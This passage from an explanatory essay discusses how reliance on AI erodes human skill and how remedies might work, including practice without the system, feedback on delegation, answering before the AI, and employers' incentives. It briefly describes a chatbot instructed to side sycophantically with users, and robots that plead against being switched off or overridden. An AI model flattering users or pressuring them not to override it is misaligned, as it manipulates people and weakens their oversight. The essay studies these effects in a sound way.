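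Rinta-Kahila (2024) argues that annual and quarterly targets favour this kind of short-term gain over expertise. AccComp's accounting manager still thought highly of the old program after what had happened. He had told the researchers that he could never undervalue know-how, but that margins in outsourced accounting were so thin that automation was the way to go.

A firm can also become dependent on AI by training fewer beginners. Rinta-Kahila told Lenharo that he expects AI to take over basic tasks that people used to do early in their careers, and that future programmers, accountants and lawyers may not understand the foundations of their work. If he is right, a firm may not notice the problem until the senior staff who can still catch errors retire. Bainbridge reported a similar concern about automated plants.

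Eventually a firm may have nobody left who can check the system. AccComp had concentrated its knowledge in one accountant, who was unhappy about the decision to drop the program and left soon afterwards. The program's makers held much of the remaining expertise. A firm in this position has little bargaining power if its supplier raises prices, and it may not be able to tell whether a competing product leaves out something important.

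But AccComp escaped lock-in because its supplier was still in business, it still had the old reports, and the head of the unit knew the work well. When she asked an accountant where some figures came from, she was surprised to hear only that they came from the program's report. A firm without such a person might not think to ask. Outside pressure can also prevent lock-in, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that hospitals, for example, may face stronger demands to keep their staff competent.

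It is hard to know how many firms are in AccComp's position. The researchers found the problem by accident, during a broader study of automation, and only because the managers had removed the program for unrelated reasons. Firms that keep their software may have lost as much skill without finding out, or may have lost very little.

### Which links the researchers saw

The Polish colonoscopy study measured unaided performance but not confidence. The young adults who felt dependent on chatbots described losing confidence, but they did not take a skills test.

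| Source | What the researchers saw or heard about | What they inferred, assumed or did not study |
|---|---|---|
| Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, on the accounting firm | Less practice and checking, missing skills, and unquestioning acceptance of the program's output | Inferred that lost skill increased reliance; did not find that self-doubt caused deference while the program was in use |
| Sharma and colleagues, on Claude | Users handing over judgements and actions, and a rise in disempowerment potential among rated conversations | Did not study skill, or whether the same users became more deferential |
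| Survey of UK employees | Self-reported confidence after brief review, deference, and difficulty working without AI | Did not study which came first, or test unaided performance |
| *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* | No new observations; cites reports of inattentive approval and unfamiliarity with code | Assumed that these effects build on one another in the same supervisors |

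## How the cycle might be broken

AccComp's accountants relearned their work after managers took the program away, but most organisations will want to keep a useful system, so they need remedies that work alongside it. A remedy only has to weaken one link enough that each round of lost skill and extra delegation is smaller than the last. Researchers have tested remedies for single links, usually within one session, but nobody seems to have tested one against the whole cycle.

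### Practice without the system

The obvious way to protect a skill is to keep doing some of the work unaided. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, says the most straightforward remedy for deskilling, at least in principle, is to restore the lost practice. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) recommends alternating between assisted and unassisted work, with tasks that get harder over time. No published trial seems to have tested this advice by assigning some professionals to regular AI-free work and comparing them with their colleagues.

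Airlines have more experience with the problem, because autopilots do most of the flying. In 2013 the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), urged airlines to let pilots practise flying by hand. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) advises airlines to encourage this when conditions permit, occasionally for whole departures and arrivals. It leaves the captain to decide when it is safe. It warns against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. The European regulator, EASA, also encourages practice but doesn't think the problem warrants a binding directive.

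It is unclear whether this advice worked. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) is an audit by the US transport department's watchdog. According to AVweb's *FAA Rapped On Pilot Skills*, the auditors found that the FAA had not evaluated whether pilots were flying by hand more. PBS's *Report government not ensuring airline pilots skills are sharp* adds that two of the nine airlines the auditors visited actively discouraged hand flying. A safety advisory for the Americas, RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), reports that pilots flew by hand for less than five minutes per flight on average in a sample of three large airlines. Without a comparable figure from before 2013, this average doesn't show whether practice rose or fell, but five minutes leaves little time to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand.

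Some pilots also have a reason to avoid practice, because airlines check flight data for deviations and they fear being punished for flying by hand. RASG-PA advises airlines to tolerate larger deviations from pilots who are practising. According to Halldale's trade report *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, the same fear contributes to a continuing loss of skill, along with restrictive policies and too much reliance on simulators. A hospital would create a similar problem if it asked the radiologist to practise unaided and then held her slower readings against her.

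The evidence that practice matters is stronger than the evidence that encouraging it works. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. RASG-PA reports that short-haul pilots, who take off and land more often, made smaller errors than long-haul pilots. The pilots were not randomly assigned to short or long flights, so other differences between them may have contributed.

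The kind of practice seems to matter too. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* describes a simulator test of 16 airline pilots. Their instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even among those who rarely practised. But Werfelman (2015) reports that they had lost proficiency in some of the thinking manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Bainbridge had expected fine control to suffer most. If radiology is similar, the radiologist needs to practise interpreting whole scans, not just confirming the aid's marks.

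Some regulators require regular practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes the US rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to stay active. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning, and every operator takes an annual operating test. Airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in their type of aircraft within the past 90 days. These rules guarantee some practice, but Gan and Gan accept that the evidence from these professions doesn't isolate the effect of practice on later unaided performance.

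### Work that people keep on purpose

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) suggest that software that divides work between people and AI should occasionally give people tasks that would otherwise go to AI, purely to maintain their skill. For junior staff, the software would track their progress and choose tasks at the edge of their ability. It would supply templates at first and withdraw them as the person improved. All three researchers work at Google DeepMind, and their paper does not test these proposals.

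Customers or patients may get worse work if professionals sometimes work without the aid. If the aid improves cancer detection, a hospital can't easily justify reading some women's scans without it. But the radiologist can read a scan alone first and then check it with the aid. The patient gets both readings, and the hospital loses only time.

*Proximal State Nudging* (2026) applies a related idea to tasks where a person and an AI system share control, such as performance driving. The assistance steers users towards situations they can learn from, and the paper reports that this can help prevent skill loss while performance stays high. However, unlike a driver, who finds out at once whether she took a corner well, a radiologist may wait months to learn whether she was right.

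Software designers can also make help slightly harder to get. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people used a simulated AI assistant more when it was easier to get help, and those who asked for help did worse once it was gone. Weaker puzzle solvers may have asked for more help, so asking may not have caused the lower scores. The paper suggests interfaces that encourage a first attempt, delay help or give partial hints.

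### Showing people how much they delegate

People might delegate less if they could see how much they were delegating. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 704 UK adults, who practised fractions and then took a test without AI. Four of the five groups could ask an AI assistant for general guidance, an intermediate result or the full answer.

Between problems, some participants saw a message about how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their learning. Others earned ten points for a correct answer if they had used no AI or only general guidance, five if they had used an intermediate result, and one if they had used the full answer. Another group got both the message and the points.

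| Group | Practice problems on which they took the full answer | Score on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Not applicable | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would take the full answer and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half. The points had no clear effect on either, but they led people to ask for help on fewer problems. People given feedback still asked for full answers, but they were less likely to do so twice in a row. After taking one, they took the next one too in 56% of cases, compared with 70% without feedback.

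The evidence for better test scores is fairly weak. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.98 to 2.33, which just includes 1, or no effect, and the result counts as significant only because the researchers had planned a one-sided test. There was also little harm to prevent, since access to AI by itself didn't clearly lower scores. These adults spent a single session on school arithmetic, whereas a radiologist who saw the same message every day might soon stop reading it.

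The experiment also offers some support for premise 4. Participants who were less confident that they could do the task without AI took more full answers. How much participants trusted AI made no clear difference. But the less confident participants also did worse on the test, so they may have taken more answers because they needed more help.

A message like this costs very little to display, but the company that makes the assistant has to decide to show it.

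### Interventions in the mathematical model

Huang and Vishnoi use their model to ask how interventions might change the whole cycle. A useful intervention moves the model's boundary between high-skill and low-skill outcomes so that fewer people are on the wrong side. One option is to attach a cost to delegation, written λ (lambda), which could represent friction in the software or a person's own concern for her future skill:

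Rate of change of p = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)² − λ]

Suppose λ is 0.05 and the other parameters have their usual values. At a skill of 0.4, the boundary rises from about 24% of tasks delegated to about 32%, so the trainee who started by delegating 30% now ends up with high skill. A λ of this size would exactly cancel the push towards delegation that self-doubt or discomfort added in the earlier extension.

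Another option is to penalise detected AI-generated work by raising its loss from (1 − θₐ)² to 1 − θₐ. For an AI with a skill of 0.5, the loss rises from 0.25 to 0.50. If a teacher detects a fifth of such work, the average loss is 0.30, which discourages delegation as much as adding 0.05 to the loss every time would. This might suit homework that students are supposed to do alone, though a teacher could also accuse honest students. It makes no sense in a hospital that wants its doctors to use the aid.

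Huang and Vishnoi also consider people who cut their delegation faster, for example twice as fast, when their own work turns out better than the AI's. This protects more of the people who are already better than the AI. It doesn't move the boundary for the trainees with a skill of 0.4, because the faster response starts only once a trainee has overtaken the AI.

Changing delegation more slowly in both directions has mixed effects. If the adaptation speed κ falls from 3 to 1, the boundary at a skill of 0.4 rises from about 24% to about 29%, because a beginner has more time to improve before she hands over too much. But at a skill of 0.6, the boundary falls from about 43% to about 38%, because someone who is better than the AI takes longer to reclaim her work. In this model, it therefore helps to increase delegation slowly but reduce it quickly.

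A hospital could help trainees follow the first half of that rule. It could keep the trainee who starts by delegating 30% at that level until she is better than the AI. She could then choose freely how much to delegate and still end up with high skill. But this wouldn't work if the AI improved to a skill of 0.6, because her skill levels off at about 0.54 when she delegates 30%, so she would never overtake it.

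Huang and Vishnoi did not try any of these interventions on people, and the percentages depend on the same high decay rate as before.

### Answering before the AI does

A radiologist can't disagree with an AI aid if she never forms her own opinion. Cognitive forcing functions interrupt people and make them think before they accept an easy answer. They began in fields such as medicine and aviation, with checklists and rules that require a doctor to consider a second diagnosis. A common version for AI hides the system's recommendation until the person has answered.

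The best-known test is by Buçinca and colleagues (2021). According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), forcing people in that test to think about the AI's suggestions reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but they often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

Other results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence in psychiatry. They failed especially with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that forcing may make automation bias worse in some settings, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians, who may learn to click through constant interruptions.

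Answering before seeing an AI's advice doesn't stop people from deferring to it. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked 348 people to make 50 predictions each, such as whether someone described in a short profile earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then answered again. Each adviser was right 70% of the time.

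In the income task, participants whose first answer was right sometimes received wrong advice. When it came from a single adviser, they kept their own answer about half the time. When three advisers all agreed, they kept it only 21% of the time, but when one of the three dissented, they kept it 60% of the time. The other two tasks, on reoffending and dating, showed the same pattern.

In two of the three tasks, consulting three advisers still made people slightly more accurate than consulting one. In the income task, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%. Consulting five advisers did not help further. Following a unanimous panel is often sensible, because the five advisers were highly accurate when they all agreed, but it also leads people to abandon correct answers. A hospital that adds a second or third aid should therefore make it easy to see when the aids disagree.

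The researchers didn't choose at random which cases would split the advisers in the experiment, so those cases may have differed in other ways. Everyone also answered before seeing the advice, so the results can't show whether people would have deferred even more if they had seen it at the start.

Whether or not it reduces deference, answering first gives the radiologist practice on every scan she handles this way. It also leaves a record of her own opinion, which the hospital can later compare with the diagnosis. But it takes up most of the time the aid would have saved on those scans, and the hospital and the aid's manufacturer have to agree to hide the rating until she answers.

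### Explanations that help people check or learn

Explanations are less annoying than forced delays, but they don't always reduce over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations helped only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. An aid that outlines a suspicious patch might meet this condition, because the radiologist can look there at once, but one that writes three paragraphs on breast density probably wouldn't. Explanations can also make people more willing to accept wrong advice.

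A designer could write explanations that teach, for example by having the system ask the radiologist what she notices before pointing it out. The guided tutor in the study by Bastani and colleagues seems to have prevented harm without building extra skill, so it is not evidence that such explanations would rebuild a specialist's lost skill.

### Unaided tests with feedback

People can't correct a decline in their skills if they don't notice it, and they are poor judges of their own skills. Gillen (2010) describes a study of 30 airline pilots who flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but their performance on every manoeuvre was below the standard for US airline pilot certification. About 75% of them said they practised these skills often, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The pilots were tested only once, so the study can't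 show that their skills had declined, but it shows why employers shouldn't rely on asking people whether they are still competent.

An annual test like the reactor operators' could show that the radiologist's skill has declined overall. To know when to override the aid, she also needs to see which cases she judged correctly and the aid got wrong. Feedback about AI use doesn't seem to provide this information. In the fractions experiment, Maier and colleagues found no clear improvement in how accurately participants judged their own performance, even though the participants took fewer full answers from the AI.

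Testing can also backfire. If the radiologist learns that she is worse than she thought and gets no chance to improve, Lee and Moray's account predicts that she will delegate more. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, accurate feedback leads a struggling trainee to hand over her work. A hospital should therefore follow a poor score with extra practice. It would need archived scans with known diagnoses. It would also need a rule that managers can't use the results to punish people, because otherwise radiologists may avoid the tests as pilots avoid hand flying.

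### Making it easier to disagree

If people hesitate to override a system because it seems to have a stake in the decision, its designers can remove whatever gives that impression. The aid shouldn't express a hope that the radiologist will agree, mention how hard it worked on a rating or plead with her when she overrides it. It could ask what she sees differently and then accept her decision. Tomašev and colleagues similarly propose that AI agents should challenge clear human errors but remain open to valid overrides.

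This advice is inferred from studies of human advisers and of robots that object to being switched off. Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment gives some reason to doubt it, because people did not conform more on average when the three AI advisers were presented in a more human-like way. Seeming human is different from seeming to have something to lose, but the result suggests that a friendly tone alone may not do much harm.

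Two more remedies come from research on human advisers. In the dice experiments by Sah and colleagues, people found it easier to refuse bad advice when an outside party disclosed the adviser's interest, and when they could decide without the adviser knowing their choice. By analogy, the hospital should be the one to explain who profits from the aid's advice, and the aid shouldn't respond to overrides. But when Greubel and colleagues disclosed a bank's interest in a chatbot's advice, this made no clear difference to whether people followed it. The pressure these remedies would relieve may be weak or absent when the adviser is an AI system.

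The hospital needs to know about overrides to learn from them, so keeping them completely private would also be a mistake. It could instead make overriding the aid routine. The radiologist would enter her rating with the same number of clicks whether or not she agreed with the aid, and her manager would see monthly totals alongside later diagnoses. This would remove practical deterrents as well as social ones, so it may be worth doing even if nobody worries about offending the software.

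Warnings have been disappointing. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI. A third saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth saw the same warning with a statement that this harms relationships and well-being.

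The basic banner had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and made them slightly less willing to use it again. But the warnings did not clearly make people less sure that they were in the right, or more willing to repair the conflict. This resembles the dice experiments, in which people who learned of an adviser's incentive became more suspicious of the advice but no better at resisting it.

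The title slightly overstates the result, because the study can't rule out a small benefit. The researchers decided in advance that the smallest effect of interest was 0.15 standard deviations, but their confidence intervals for the stronger warnings include a reduction of about 0.20 in participants' belief that they were right. The participants were also judging their own conduct in a quarrel, so the experiment didn't test overrides. Even so, legislators considering such labels shouldn't assume that people who trust a chatbot less will also be less influenced by it.

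### Who pays for the slower work

Most of these remedies require people to do work that the system would have done for them, and many people would rather not. Rewards can change this to some extent. The points in the fractions experiment led people to use the assistant less, but their test scores did not clearly improve. Employers also benefit from faster work, which is why an administrator in the study by Ehsan and colleagues thought manual practice would be hard to win support for.

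An employer may neglect practice even if it fully understands the risk. Gan and Gan model an organisation that uses both people and an automated checker to find errors, and decides how much to spend on keeping its people skilled. The better the checker is, the less an extra unit of human skill adds while the checker is working. The table gives a numerical example.

| | Least informative checker | Most informative checker |
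|---|---|---|
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when the checker first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

With the most informative checker, the organisation stops paying for routine practice. It starts to rebuild skill when the checker fails, and within ten periods the gap between the two cases shrinks to six percentage points. These numbers are illustrative. In the model, the organisation gives up practice deliberately, because a better checker lowers the expected total cost of errors and practice. It has even less reason to pay for practice if it doesn't bear the full cost of its errors.

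Telling managers about deskilling may therefore not be enough. A regulator could require an organisation to detect at least half of all errors during any failure. In the example, this would add nothing to costs with the less informative checkers and about 15% with the best one. The organisation would also need a reserve of skill, because training takes time. If new training takes four periods to have an effect and people lose 10% of their skill each period, the organisation has to start with about 37% more skill than the minimum.

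An easier stopgap is for people to accept more false alarms during a failure. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% lets them detect 50.6% of errors at the start, instead of 21.5%. In breast screening, this would mean recalling many more healthy women for further tests, so it would be tolerable only for a short outage.

Requiring every firm to pay for practice would also help firms with thin margins, such as AccComp, because no firm would lose clients to a cheaper rival that had skipped it.

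### A week for the radiologist

Suppose the radiologist reads 60 scans a day, or 300 a week. A scan takes her three minutes alone and two minutes with the aid, so the aid saves her five hours a week. The table shows how she might use some of that time to help break the cycle. All the times are invented.

| When | What she does | Link it protects | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Rates all 60 scans before she sees the aid's ratings | Practice and skill (premises 1 and 2) | 60 minutes |
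| Other days | Rates first only the five scans a day about which the aid is least certain | Practice, and forming her own opinion before she can defer | 20 minutes |
| Wednesday | Reads ten archived scans without the aid, predicts her score and then sees the diagnoses | Match between skill and self-confidence (premise 3) | 30 minutes |
| Friday | Reviews past disagreements in which a later diagnosis showed who was right | Self-confidence and deference (premise 4) | 15 minutes |
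| Every day | Enters her rating in the same way whether or not she agrees, and gets no response from the aid | Cost of disagreeing (the side premise) | None |

The extra work takes 125 minutes, so the hospital keeps just under three of the five hours the aid saves. It also has to shorten her lists by 125 minutes, or she will drop the practice in the first busy week and move back towards delegation under pressure of work. The shorter lists guard against the step from deference to more delegation (premise 5).

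Every patient still gets the aid's rating, so the radiologist's practice doesn't make anyone's care worse. On most days she reads first only when the aid is uncertain. This adds friction where uncertainty or stakes are high, as Tomašev and colleagues advise, because people stop paying attention to constant requests.

If about six women in 1,000 have cancer, as in the Swedish trial, Monday's batch of 60 scans will include a cancer only about once every three weeks. The hospital can choose Wednesday's archived scans so that half show cancer, including some cancers that the aid missed. The archived scans also test how well she reads without an aid to catch her mistakes. On Monday she might look less carefully because she knows that the aid will check.

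A trainee would need a different schedule. She might rate every scan herself first, and start to delegate only once her Wednesday scores were as good as the aid's on the same scans. This would follow from Huang and Vishnoi's model, and also from the simpler worry that she can't maintain a skill she never acquired.

Nobody has tested this schedule, and one full day a week is a guess, so the FAA's warning about quotas without scientific evidence applies to it. The hospital could adjust the amount of practice based on Wednesday's scores, but it would have to combine several months of results because ten scans a week are too few to judge a radiologist on. If it randomly chose half of its radiologists to start the schedule six months before the rest, it could also find out whether the practice was worth the time.
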